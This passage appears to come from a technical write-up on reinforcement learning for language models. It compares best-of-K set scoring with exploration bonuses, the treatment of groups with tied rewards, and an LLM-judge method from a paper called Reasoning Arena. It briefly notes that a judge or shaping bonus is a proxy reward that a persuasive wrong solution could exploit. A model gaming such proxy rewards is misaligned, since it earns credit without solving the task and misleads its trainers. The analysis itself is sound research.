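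### Can set scoring replace exploration bonuses?

Nishimori and colleagues present retrying as a way to explore without bonuses. Set scoring adds nothing to the reward of any single outcome, so a wrong answer never outranks a right one merely because it is strange. Diversity bonuses, by contrast, can favour a sampler that is wrong half the time over one that is almost always right, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed. Replacing an answer with a better one also never lowers the set's score under the maximum or the log-mean-exp, though it can under the softmax-weighted average.

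Set scoring can only use existing differences in reward between candidates. If all candidates in a group earn the same reward, the centred credits are zero for every K, as are the GRPO and softmax advantages. Reweighting doesn't help, because with 0-or-1 rewards the methods that Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse only rescale the contrast between right and wrong answers, and the answers in such a group are all right or all wrong.

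A larger K leaves more groups without a training signal. With groups of 16 and centred credits for K = 8, a group gives no signal if nine or more answers are right, because every set of eight then contains a right one. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, this happens in 40% of groups, compared with almost none under ordinary training. On a prompt that it solves 2% of the time, 72% of groups contain only wrong answers and give no signal under either method.

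Some training systems discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and sample new ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proves that this leaves the average gradient per generated answer unchanged, because each update is stronger but requires proportionally more answers. Discarding groups therefore can't stop a collapse into abstention, and by the same argument it can't make up for the missing signal in best-of-K training.

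In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model mainly on maths and science, with eight answers per prompt. When all the answers in a group earned the same reward, a much larger language model compared them in pairs and ranked them by the quality of their reasoning. This happened in 43–47% of groups, depending on the version of the method. Early in training, most of these groups contained only wrong answers, and later more of them contained only right ones.

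The model's average score on six benchmarks was 53.9%, compared with 46.3% for training without the judge. Using the judge on every group gave 51.6%, so keeping the exact checker for groups where it could distinguish the answers helped. The method also halved the number of answers generated per update, because it no longer had to replace groups whose answers all got the same score. Part of the gain probably came from the stronger model's knowledge of good reasoning, which neither a set score nor a simple exploration bonus would supply.

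The judge is also a proxy reward. Zhou and colleagues rescale its ratings so that the best solution in a group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if all the solutions are wrong. A persuasive wrong solution can therefore get the same reward as a right one in another group, though it can't outrank a right solution in its own group.

Potential-based shaping can't provide the missing signal when training credits whole answers. If all candidates start from the same prompt, end with zero potential and have equal returns, shaping leaves those returns equal. Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover any bonus that does separate them, so the designer has to check whether a model could get the bonus without solving the problem. Giving the bonus only in groups where all returns are equal, and measuring it relative to the group's average, at least prevents it from competing with a right answer to the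 same prompt.
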